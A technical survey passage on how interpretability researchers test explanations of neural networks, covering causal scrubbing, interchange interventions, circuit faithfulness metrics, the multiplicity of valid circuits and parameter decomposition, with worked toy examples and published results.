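Chan and colleagues first applied the method to a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 round brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The model was 99.99% accurate on randomly generated strings. Earlier work had led them to believe that the model applied two tests. The counting test checks that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting test checks, from right to left, that opening brackets never outnumber closing ones. A first-layer head measures the proportion of opening brackets from each position to the end of the string. Later layers turn these proportions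 into yes-or-no results, and three heads carry the results to the place from which the answer is read.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads carry the counting test, one carries the nesting test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The two counting heads also check that the first bracket is an opening one | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| As above, plus how the nesting head gets its result at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
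| As above, with a more accurate account of the first-layer head's attention | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| As above, plus how the counting heads get their result | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The scores fell when the researchers made the description more detailed and rose when they corrected those details. The nesting head was the hardest to describe because it responds to a failure at any single position. Scrubbing gave it up to 40 signals from separate inputs, so one signal that wrongly indicated a failure was enough to change the answer. Chan and colleagues also note that the first score of 88% did not reveal the missing check on the first bracket. They knew to look for it because they had already studied the model in other ways.

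The percentages of loss recovered make the results look better than the losses themselves do. The shuffled baseline has a loss of 4.30, because the model is extremely confident and shuffling often makes it confidently wrong. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that gave every string a 26% probability of being balanced would have a loss of about 0.57. The most detailed hypothesis recovers 72% of the loss, but the scrubbed model's loss is still 1.22, about twice that program's. Its accuracy of 82% is only modestly better than the 74% from always answering "unbalanced".

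### Scores for induction heads

The second study was about induction in a two-layer attention-only language model trained on web text. If "Durs" was followed by "ley" earlier in the text, an induction head copies "ley" when "Durs" appears again. In the usual account, the head's query comes only from the current token, its key comes from a first-layer head that looks one token back, and what it copies comes only from the attended token.

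Chan and colleagues found two induction heads and tested them only after tokens where induction tends to help. Replacing both heads' outputs with their outputs on another text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The induction scores measure this difference of 0.053, so they can't be compared with the bracket scores.

The claim about copying recovered 90% of the difference, the claim about keys 79% and the claim about queries 51%. All three together recovered 35%. Some of the researchers behind the usual account had guessed roughly this figure in advance, so they already knew that it was a simplification. The researchers then changed the hypothesis step by step:

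| Change to the hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| None (the usual account) | 35% |
| All first-layer heads contribute, through their typical attention to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Queries and keys draw on the last three tokens | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads work in some unspecified way | 91% |
| Three of those four act as if they attended only to the current token; the fourth returns to its typical attention | 86% |
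| The fourth, which looks one token back, behaves differently around certain tokens, such as quotation marks | 89% |

The fourth row has the best score, but its hypothesis is less specific than the two after it. Leaving those four heads alone raised the score by removing part of the test. A hypothesis that allowed no swaps would score 100%. The final 89% is more informative than the earlier 91% because it comes from a test with more swapping, though Chan and colleagues say the last change is clearly still somewhat wrong.

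### False hypotheses that pass

The procedure uses a hypothesis only to decide which inputs count as equivalent. Suppose someone thinks the invented network finds the larger of x and y and checks whether it is at least 5. Their hypothesis always gives the same answer as the network, so it allows the same swaps at the output and gets a perfect score. The test can distinguish the hypothesis from what the network does only if they also specify where the larger number is stored. If they choose A, scrubbing may replace the value of A for (7, 2) with its value for (3, 7), since 7 is the larger number in both. A is then 0 instead of 1, and some answers become wrong.

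The data also limits the test. If x is never 5 in the dataset, the thresholds of 5 and 6 lead to the same swaps and both hypotheses score 100%. The bracket scores apply only to randomly generated strings. The model's training data also included tricky strings on which it performed poorly, and Chan and colleagues left these out partly because its behaviour on them would have been harder to explain. Olah's worry about explanations built on narrow sets of inputs applies here.

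A third weakness is that the test compares average losses, so errors in a hypothesis can cancel out. In an example from Chan and colleagues, an induction head adds 10 to the logit of the correct token, a second head subtracts 3, and other parts of the network add 3, for a total of 10. A hypothesis that mentions only the induction head also predicts 10, so it passes even though it leaves out two mechanisms. Chan and colleagues don't expect errors to cancel this neatly very often, but it could happen if a researcher kept adding helpful parts to a hypothesis until the score looked right.

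Scrubbing can even give the network information that it lacks. Chan and colleagues imagine a game in which a model guesses one bit of a code that it can't compute. In easy rounds it gains 2 points for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one. In hard rounds it gains 10 or loses 20, and it can pass for 0 points. The best strategy is to guess in easy rounds and pass in hard ones, which earns an average of 0.25 points per round if both kinds are equally common.

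Suppose we test the false hypothesis that the model outputs the correct answer in hard rounds. When the reference is a hard round, scrubbing selects inputs for which the hypothesis predicts the same answer. Half of these are easy rounds in which the model's guess happened to match. The scrubbed model therefore answers half the hard rounds correctly and passes on the rest. Its average score rises to about 2.6 points, ten times the real model's, because the choice of swaps depended on the correct answers.

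Comparing the original and scrubbed outputs one input at a time would expose this trick, since the real model passes in every hard round. Chan and colleagues preferred to compare averages because an input-by-input comparison would also penalise a hypothesis for failing to explain random noise, such as interference between features. This is reasonable only if the noise can be ignored, which is doubtful for hostile inputs. Comparing outputs also wouldn't reveal the two missing mechanisms in the induction example, because the total is 10 either way.

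### Letting an adversary choose

As their main repair, Chan and colleagues propose letting an adversary add to the hypothesis. The combined hypothesis allows a swap only if both the original and the addition allow it. In the induction example, the adversary would add the head that subtracts 3. Scrubbing would then preserve that head's effect, and the predicted logit would fall from 10 to 7, showing that the original hypothesis had left something out.

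The researchers split the bracket model's nesting signal into several pieces and drew each from a different input. The score rose from 77% to 84%, even though the hypothesis had become more specific and should have been harder to pass. They concluded that mixing the pieces had diluted the false alarms, so the improvement was not legitimate. An adversary could return the score to 77% by requiring all the pieces to come from the same input, which the hypothesis also allowed.

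An adversary could also pick the most damaging permitted swap for each reference input. In the invented network, the correct hypothesis would still score 100%. The hypothesis with the threshold of 6 would fall from 78% to 20%, because every input with x below 6 and y below 5 could now give a wrong answer. The claim that only x matters would fall from 33% to −33%. Errors in some places could no longer offset improvements in others. But a single rare exception could make a nearly correct hypothesis score very badly, so the average score is still useful for judging how wrong a hypothesis is.

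Neither kind of adversary can expose a flaw in a description if none of the permitted swaps changes the network's output. Someone who thinks the network computes the larger number, but doesn't say where, still scores 100%. The description with the wrong threshold also scores 100% if x is never 5, unless the adversary can add new inputs.

If an adversary redraws the network's calculation in a form that doesn't fit the original hypothesis, there may be no way to combine the two. Chan and colleagues had no general solution to this problem. The Alignment Research Center, whose ideas were behind much of the proposal, had worked on essentially the same problem without solving it. Chan and colleagues suspect that no efficient procedure can reject every false hypothesis.

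### Swaps that should change the answer

Causal scrubbing mostly makes swaps that should not change the network's answer, while a related test, the interchange intervention, makes swaps that should change it in a particular way. The interchange intervention is part of causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple algorithm counts as a faithful simplification of a network. *Causal Abstraction* gives a general account of the theory.

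The test uses two inputs, a base and a source. In the invented network, let the base be (7, 2) and the source (1, 9). We run the network on the base but set A to 0, its value on the source. B is also 0, so the output changes from 1 to 0. The algorithm predicts the same result, because "x is at least 5" is false for the source and "y is at least 5" is false for the base. If the output had stayed at 1, A could not have had the role that the algorithm assigns to it.

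Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. It is one way to grade a description's faithfulness rather than just pass or fail it. If we use the wrong threshold of 6 for A and swap A between random inputs, the prediction fails only when the source has x = 5 and the base has y below 5. This happens in 5% of cases, so the accuracy is 95%. The same mistake scored 78% under causal scrubbing, so scores from the two methods can't be compared directly.

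Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that researchers have to work out which hypotheses to test, and may miss a real structure if they test the wrong ones. In a large network, a step of the algorithm may be spread over many neurons. A later method, distributed alignment search, therefore searches for the step by training an alignment map, a reversible function that translates a layer's activations into new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of these coordinates between two inputs and translates the result back into activations, which the network then uses. Training adjusts the map so that the network's answers after the swaps match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible.

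### When the map does the work

A learned map can carry out the algorithm itself. Take a second invented network that gives the same answers as the first. It keeps x and y as they are, finds the larger, and returns 1 if that number is at least 5. It never checks x on its own. But a map can split x into two coordinates:

x = 5s + r, where s is 1 if x ≥ 5 and 0 otherwise

A 7 becomes s = 1 and r = 2, and a 1 becomes s = 0 and r = 1. With (7, 2) as the base and (1, 9) as the source, swapping s gives s = 0 and r = 2, which the map translates back into x = 2. The network now works with (2, 2) and returns 0, as the algorithm with A and B predicts. Every such swap succeeds because the map makes the comparison that the network doesn't, so the algorithm gets 100% on a network that works in another way.

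Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this problem is very general. If there are no limits on the map, then any algorithm for a task passes every interchange intervention on any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
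- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof depends mainly on the second condition, that no two inputs share the same activations. The activations then identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can look up what the algorithm would compute for it. The third condition lets the map write back activations that make the network give whatever answer the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues argue that their conditions are realistic, and prove that the second almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding.

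Their experiments suggest that training can find such maps in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and answers accordingly. The researchers tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a complicated non-linear map, the algorithm reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task and so don't meet the last condition of the theorem.

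In a smaller network, trained to compare pairs of inputs, simple linear maps worked much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones, but with non-linear maps this difference disappeared. A researcher who tried only linear maps might have concluded that the network uses the relevant information early on. One algorithm, which only copies the first input before computing the answer, stayed at about 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small for it. By the theorem, a suitable map exists for any algorithm, but training may not find it.

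Causal scrubbing has a similar weakness, even though it doesn't train a map. Chan and colleagues let researchers rewrite a network in any form that gives the same outputs, including one that replaces x with 5s + r. If the hypothesis includes s and treats r as irrelevant, scrubbing the second invented network recovers 100% of the loss. Chan and colleagues used rewritings like this for good reasons, such as separating what they could predict about a head's output from the remainder, but they also call the freedom to rewrite one of the biggest theoretical problems with their approach.

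The natural response is to allow only linear maps. A linear map can only recombine activations in fixed proportions, so it can't split x at 5, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complicated map was nearly perfect from the start. This makes the linear results more believable, but a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may also have learned part of the task. Linear maps could also miss some concepts, since Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models encode some of them, including aspects of syntax, in non-linear ways.

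The researcher has to choose the map, and should have some reason to expect a particular kind of encoding. A map can also be checked without knowing the encoding, by testing it on inputs left out of its training. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, its accuracy was low. The perfect scores came from tests that reused the training names. An interchange result from a flexible map therefore deserves little trust until the same map has worked on left-out inputs.

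## Intervention experiments: keeping one part of the network and removing the rest

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions test a description of what each part of a network does. Researchers can also make a more modest claim about a circuit, that its parts are enough to produce some behaviour. To test this, they keep the circuit running, replace the signals from the rest of the network, and check whether the behaviour remains.

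In 2022, Kevin Wang, Buck Shlegeris and three colleagues described a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. It handles sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model usually continues with "Mary", the indirect object. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later attention away from "John", and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also has negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to, and backup name movers, which do the copying if a researcher ablates the main ones.

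### How researchers score a circuit

To score this circuit, a researcher runs the model on a prompt and applies zero, mean or resampling ablation to every head except the 26 in the circuit. Those 26 compute as usual on whatever input they now receive. The researcher then compares the final output with the intact model's.

One common measure is the margin, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name, averaged over many prompts:

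score = (circuit's margin − empty circuit's margin) / (model's margin − empty circuit's margin)

The empty circuit, with every head replaced, scores 0 and the whole model scores 1. Another measure is the KL divergence.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* showed in 2024 that a circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on the kind of ablation. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), the indirect-object circuit scored 0.96 under mean ablation, 0.64 under resampling from prompts that contain three different names, and 0.91 when the removed parts were replaced with constants trained to keep the output as close as possible to the full model's. Depending on which score they saw, a reader could conclude that the same circuit accounts for nearly all of the behaviour or about two-thirds of it.

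A higher score isn't always better. A circuit found by an automated method scored 1.49 under mean ablation, so its margin was larger than the full model's.

The score also depends on what "keeping" a component means. A circuit may include only one of a head's many outgoing connections. Some researchers replace the signals on the head's other outgoing connections, while many keep every outgoing connection of any head the circuit uses. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) scored the same circuits both ways in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* and found that keeping every connection raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

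### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Suppose a network receives a whole number x from 0 to 9 and returns x + 3. It does this by adding x to a signal c, which another component always sets to 8, and then subtracting 5:

output = ReLU(x + c − 5)

Now compare two circuits of the same size. One keeps the connection from x and replaces c. The other keeps the connection from c and replaces x. If every value of x is equally common, their average errors are:

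| What replaces the missing signal | Error when the circuit keeps x | Error when the circuit keeps c |
|---|---|---|
| Its value on another input | 0 | 3.3 |
| Its average | 0 | 2.5 |
| Zero | 6.5 | 4.5 |

The circuit that keeps x matches the intact network exactly under resampling and mean ablation, because c is the same for every input. Under zero ablation, its final unit receives totals that never occur in the intact network and returns 0 whenever x is 5 or less. The circuit that keeps c then scores better, even though it returns 3 for every x.

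In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this kind of problem context distortion. The ablation is meant to isolate the circuit, but it also changes the inputs the circuit receives. They tested whether this leads researchers to choose the wrong circuit in practice.

They compared circuits of equal size in pairs, using two numbers for each circuit. The validation score, F, is the negative of the average KL divergence from the intact model on 100 prompts, so higher is better. The held-out agreement, Q, is the percentage of answers on 100 other prompts that match the intact model's. For the Greater-Than task, Q is instead the percentage of correct answers. They varied the ablation used for F but always used resampling for Q. A pair counts as misranked if the circuit with the higher Q has the lower F.

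The researchers started with published circuits for four tasks in pretrained language models, including the indirect-object task, and made variants by swapping some of the connections or heads in each circuit for others. Under resampling, F misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of the pairs of variants, depending on the task. The lowest figure was for Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small has to complete a span of years with an ending later than the start. When the researchers used zero ablation for F on the same circuits, it misranked 53.4% of the Greater-Than pairs. In those misranked pairs, the circuit that F ranked higher had a Q about 26 points lower on average.

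Zero ablation wasn't always the worst choice. In comparisons between the published indirect-object circuit and its variants, F misranked 33.9% of pairs under mean ablation and only 3.9% under zero ablation, so researchers can't single out one ablation to avoid.

The problem also affects automated searches, which use scores like F to choose what to keep. Geng and colleagues tested four methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time and makes a removal permanent if the output changes by less than a set threshold. EAP and EAP-IG estimate the effect of each connection from gradients, and Edge-SP trains a mask over the connections. The researchers ran each method 30 times on each task and compared the circuits that the same method had produced. The table shows the share of pairs that F misranked and, in brackets, how many points of Q the wrong choice cost on average:

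| Method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Under resampling, the worse circuit got the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, but it was usually only slightly worse. These rates may be high partly because many of the circuits were almost equally good. For example, the EAP-IG circuits for Greater-Than had an average Q of 99.7%, which leaves little difference to detect with 100 prompts.

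Some disagreement between F and Q is also unavoidable, because a tiny KL divergence doesn't guarantee the same top choice. If the model gives two names probabilities of 51% and 49%, a circuit that gives them 49% and 51% has a KL divergence of only 0.0008, but its top choice is the other name. This circuit does better on F than one that gives the names 90% and 10%, but worse on Q, and it isn't obvious that F's ranking is wrong.

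Changing the measure doesn't solve the problem. Geng and colleagues also tried two scores based on the difference between correct and incorrect answers, one in logits and one in probabilities. Under resampling, these misranked 16.4% and 17.6% of the pairs from the four methods, compared with 18.0% for KL divergence.

### What restoring signals can show

To test whether context distortion was responsible, the researchers selected 100 pairs of circuits from the automated searches. In each pair, the circuit ranked higher by F was worse by at least half a point of Q on both sets of prompts. They then rescored both circuits with some of the outside signals restored to their values in the intact model. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of signals, looking for one that reversed the ranking on both the validation and held-out prompts.

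They found such a selection for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 in which F had used resampling. In 60 pairs, a selection at the smallest level they tried was enough, and it typically covered 17 connections. So replacing a few signals can determine which of two circuits looks better, even when the replacements come from real prompts.

One success in up to 50 attempts was enough to count towards the 96, so that figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Restored signals can also give a circuit information that it couldn't have computed itself. In the x + 3 network, restoring c would rightly reverse the ranking, but restoring x would make the circuit that keeps only c perfect too. Geng and colleagues therefore present restoration as a way to diagnose the problem, and say that nobody yet knows how to isolate a circuit without distorting its inputs.

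A deeper limit is that Q is also measured under an intervention. When F uses zero ablation and Q uses resampling, a misranked pair shows that the two ablations rank the circuits differently. Calling the zero-ablation score wrong assumes that resampling is the better measure. That seems right for the x + 3 network. But someone who thinks a circuit should contain everything the output depends on could object that both circuits are incomplete, and that only zero ablation reveals that c is missing from the first.

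Some evidence supports using Q to judge circuits. The researchers included ten small models whose circuits were known from their construction, and those circuits had a Q of at least 97%. Q generally fell as they swapped out more of a known circuit. But for one of the four language-model tasks, completing the documentation of a Python function, the published circuit matched the model on only 34% of answers. Q measures only behavioural agreement, so the study doesn't establish which circuits are mechanistically faithful.

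### Circuits that leave out the model's mistakes

When choosing between the two names in the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small makes a mistake on only 884 of 100,000 prompts. A program that always chose the correct name would match the model on 99.1% of prompts but reproduce none of its mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind the misranking study, therefore measured agreement separately on the prompts that the model gets right and those that it gets wrong. With mean ablation, the results for the indirect-object task were:

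| Circuit | Score | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| EAP-IG | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |

The three automated methods selected circuits for matching the model's full output probabilities, including on its mistakes, and not for finding the correct name. Even so, their circuits usually gave the correct name where the model didn't. The EAP-IG circuit did best on the mistakes, but it was by far the largest, with 6,498 connections compared with 402 for ACDC.

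With only two names to choose from, a circuit can reproduce more of the model's mistakes just by making more mistakes itself. A coin toss would reproduce half of the model's mistakes. Agreement on mistakes therefore needs to be read together with agreement on correct answers. Under resampling, for example, the published circuit's agreement with the model rose to 40.6% on the mistakes but fell to 91.2% on the correct answers.

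The researchers considered whether the gap arises because mistakes are rare, so a search gains little by preserving them. In a follow-up with ACDC, they gave the mistakes half of the weight in the search. Agreement on mistakes rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. A gap also appeared on multiple-choice science questions, where the model, Gemma-2, was wrong on 38% of the examples used in the search. A circuit with 1% of the connections preserved 80.3% of the correct choices and 54.4% of the wrong ones.

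The other explanation is that mistakes tend to be close, meaning that the model only slightly favors its answer over another, so any small disturbance can change it. This accounts for part of the gap. On the same kind of science questions, a circuit for Llama-3.1 preserved 80.0% of the model's correct answers overall but only 46.7% of those as close as its mistakes. It preserved 54.9% of the mistakes, so it did no worse on mistakes than on equally close correct answers. But in the indirect-object task, the gaps remained after the researchers matched the prompts for closeness.

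One exception was the Python task, where an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's mistakes and 65.6% of its correct answers. The model is wrong about a third of the time on this task, and the same components may produce both its mistakes and its correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to add to the published indirect-object circuit to find out what it was missing. The best extension added 63 heads at particular positions in the sentence, more than tripling the number of parts. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14% to 75% on mistakes and fell only from 99.3% to 98.9% on correct answers. Random extensions with the same structure reached between 17% and 41% agreement on mistakes. Biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name, with the same drop in agreement on correct answers, reached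 only 20%.

The extended circuit reproduced 137 mistakes that the original circuit had missed. Many of these came partly from the object in the sentence, such as the bone in "gave a bone to". The researchers replaced the information that the added heads took from the object's position with the corresponding information from a prompt about a snack. This restored the correct name in 107 of the 137 cases. When they held the outputs of the S-inhibition heads fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so the object affected the answer largely by changing these heads, which steer attention away from the repeated name.

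The original circuit contains those heads but not the inputs that made them fail. It reasonably describes how GPT-2 small usually finds the indirect object, but when the full model gives a wrong answer, the circuit usually gives the right one, so it doesn't explain the mistake.

### Two pathways and three perfect circuits

Even a perfect score may not identify a single circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows this with a very small network. Its input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1:

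A = X

B = X

output = A OR B

The output always equals X. It still equals X if we keep only A or only B and set the other to zero. The circuits with A, B, or both all get a perfect score, and only the empty circuit fails.

Researchers often choose between equally good circuits by taking the smallest. That rules out the circuit with both units, which is the complete description, and leaves a tie between A and B. No general preference for simplicity can break the tie, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

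Removing one unit at a time doesn't help much either. If X is 1 and we set A to zero, B keeps the output at 1, so A seems unnecessary. The same test makes B seem unnecessary. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small can similarly hide the role of the main ones.

Setting a unit to 1 is more informative. Each circuit implies that the units it leaves out have no effect, so we can check this when X is 0:

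| | Output when A is set to 1 | Output when B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The network | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units predicts every result. Setting A or B to 1 is an interchange intervention, because 1 is the value that unit would have on the other input.

The tie also depends on the method of ablation. Setting B to zero leaves A to determine the output, because a zero doesn't change the result of an OR. If we instead replace B with its value on a random input, the circuit with only A wrongly returns 1 whenever X is 0 on the actual input and 1 on the random one. If X is equally likely to be 0 or 1, this happens a quarter of the time, and only the complete circuit is always correct. But researchers often take replacement values from prompts that lack the signal they are studying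 (here, inputs where X is 0), which would restore the tie.

In this example we know in advance that there are two pathways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that in a large network one pathway may duplicate another only in some contexts, and that finding the interventions that separate them is an open problem.

### Counting the explanations of small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how many explanations a trained network can have. They trained networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. One network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons, and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1.

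The researchers first ran every possible circuit in this network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

A neuron can fit several gates because its activation usually has more than two levels. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, giving 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible pairs. The neuron computes OR if we set the threshold between 0 and 1 and AND if we set it between 1 and 2, and nothing about the neuron itself makes either threshold a better choice.

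The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons whose values matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested the matches with interchange interventions and found 159 perfect ones, including some for each algorithm. So interventions don't always single out one explanation. These interventions changed only the neurons matched to an algorithm's steps, whereas the informative intervention in the two-pathway network changed the unit that a circuit left out.

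When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to about 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match between an algorithm and a set of neurons. The counts fell as networks had to compute more logic gates at once, but only up to about four gates.

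Larger networks have too many circuits to count completely. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers isolated the last few layers, which had only three neurons each, and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output.

Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. By that standard, the two-pathway network has three incompatible circuits, even though the complete one contains the other two. The OR and AND readings of a neuron that adds its inputs are also less opposed than they look, since both are rough versions of the same sum. Their counts therefore include both real conflicts and different simplifications of one mechanism. Even so, the counts show that an explanation can pass the usual tests perfectly without being the only one.

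### Different circuits in pretrained language models

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, so the answer to "A B C D … A B C" is D. The researchers made four sets of words, grouped by how common the words are in the models' training data, and a fifth set that mixed words from the other four. They ran ACDC three times for each set in each model, with new words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

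Circuits from the same band had slightly more connections in common than circuits from different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rare words were bigger. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of the connections that appeared in either, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. Most of the variation between circuits therefore came from running the search again with new words, rather than from how common the words were.

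The researchers then tested whether the differences mattered. They took the connections that appeared in all five sets and added those that appeared in only one. Specialised connections should help mainly with the words that produced them, but the average improvement on the other sets' words was 81% to 97% of the improvement on their own. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal signals were also interchangeable between bands. The researchers concluded that the circuits were different samples of one mechanism and called the apparent differences "phantom specialization".

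A negative result like this could mean that the tests were too weak, so the researchers also trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue. The models had to either copy from the prompt or ignore it and use a memorised answer. In six models where direct ablations had confirmed that the rules relied on different components, the same tests detected the difference. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement in the five Pythia models gave much the same result as the copying task.

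But transfer between bands was imperfect. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands reached only 71.7% on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the smaller size of the circuits for common words. This explanation is plausible because the asymmetry was mostly reversed for subject–verb agreement, where rare words did not have systematically larger circuits. The study didn't examine individual token positions or features within a component, so there could still be specialisation at that finer level.

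Other researchers have reported differences that seem more real. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced the indirect-object task one prompt at a time in GPT-2 small and two other models. The circuits fell into families based on the wording, such as the order of the names. They also cite Mahaut and Franzon (2025), who found that language models can repeat text in similar ways using different internal computations. These findings don't contradict the copying result, because changing the order of the names may call for a different calculation, whereas replacing common words with rare ones leaves the task the same. Franco and colleagues didn't test whether a circuit from one family works on prompts from another, so their families could overlap in function.

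The disagreement with Méloux and colleagues is partly about what counts as a mechanism. They treat the same algorithm in different neurons as a different explanation, because the causal path from input to output is different. Bayat Makou and colleagues treat circuits that can replace each other as versions of one mechanism. In the two-pathway network, A and B do the same job, so they count as one mechanism if mechanisms are defined by what they compute, and two if they are defined by where they are.

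Which sense matters depends on the use. Either pathway can be used to predict the output, but removing A won't disable the behaviour, because B still works. By contrast, removing a single Pythia circuit's connections while leaving the rest of the model intact reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits, and to less than half a percent for the other six. Each circuit therefore contained something the copying behaviour needed, which fits the finding that the circuits share a common core.

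Some researchers may not mind having several explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful for prediction and control, and that physics has two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that different purposes call for different explanations, but argues that anyone who claims to have found the true algorithm needs evidence that rules out the alternatives. If the evidence can't rule them out, the paper recommends reporting all the remaining explanations. The two pathways were tested only by their outputs, so it would be honest to report that either one is sufficient.

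Nobody can list the whole set for a large model, but repeated searches give some idea of its range. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping the connections that most runs select, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points in their experiments. Only 1% to 2% of the connections that appeared for just one set of words turned up in all three runs, so a researcher who ran the search once could easily have mistaken the others for part of the mechanism.

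## Adversarial tests: splitting the weights and removing the unused parts

Researchers searching for a circuit usually choose among attention heads or the connections between them, but a network's mechanisms may not follow those divisions. Parameter decomposition tries to find better components by writing the network's weights as a sum of simple parts, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. If the parts are right, researchers can remove all the parts that an input doesn't need without changing the output.

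*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be scattered over many neurons and layers, but together they make up one part of the network's weights. Removing that part should change the network's output when the network uses the fact, but not otherwise.

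### Many exact ways to split a matrix

Braun and colleagues require the parts to add up to the original weights, a property that later work calls parameter-faithfulness. This is stricter than behavioural faithfulness, but meeting it is very weak evidence that the parts are the network's mechanisms.

Take a layer that receives two numbers and returns them unchanged. Here are two exact ways to split its weight matrix (a semicolon separates the rows):

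separate: [1 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1]

mixed: [1 0; 0 1] = [0.5 0.5; 0.5 0.5] + [0.5 −0.5; −0.5 0.5]

In the separate split, each part handles one of the two numbers. In the mixed split, one part handles their sum and the other their difference. On three inputs, the parts produce:

| Input | Separate, first part | Separate, second part | Mixed, first part | Mixed, second part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
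| (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, −2) |
| (4, 4) | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) |
| (3, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, −1) |

Both splits always add up to the right output, and so do infinitely many others, because rotating the directions gives another exact split. If only one of the two numbers is nonzero at a time, as in (4, 0), the separate split needs one part per input and the mixed split needs two. If the two numbers are always equal or opposite, the mixed split needs one and the separate split needs two. The weights are the same in both cases, so only the data can give a reason to prefer one split. If every input looks like (3, 1), both splits need two parts, so the data doesn't give a reason either.

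### From attributions to random removal

The first method, which Braun and colleagues published in January 2025, made each part as large as the whole network. It used gradients to estimate how much each part contributed to the output on each input, kept a fixed number of the top-ranked parts, and trained those to reproduce the output by themselves. A penalty kept the parts simple. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with small errors, but it was hard to use on larger networks. Splitting a network into 1,000 parts took the memory of 1,000 networks, and the researcher had to guess in advance how many parts an input would need. Gradients are also often a poor guide to the effect of removing something.

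Five months later, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these large parts with rank-one matrices. A rank-one part belongs to a single weight matrix and consists of two vectors, v for what it reads and u for what it writes:

part = u vᵀ

output of the part on x = (v · x) u

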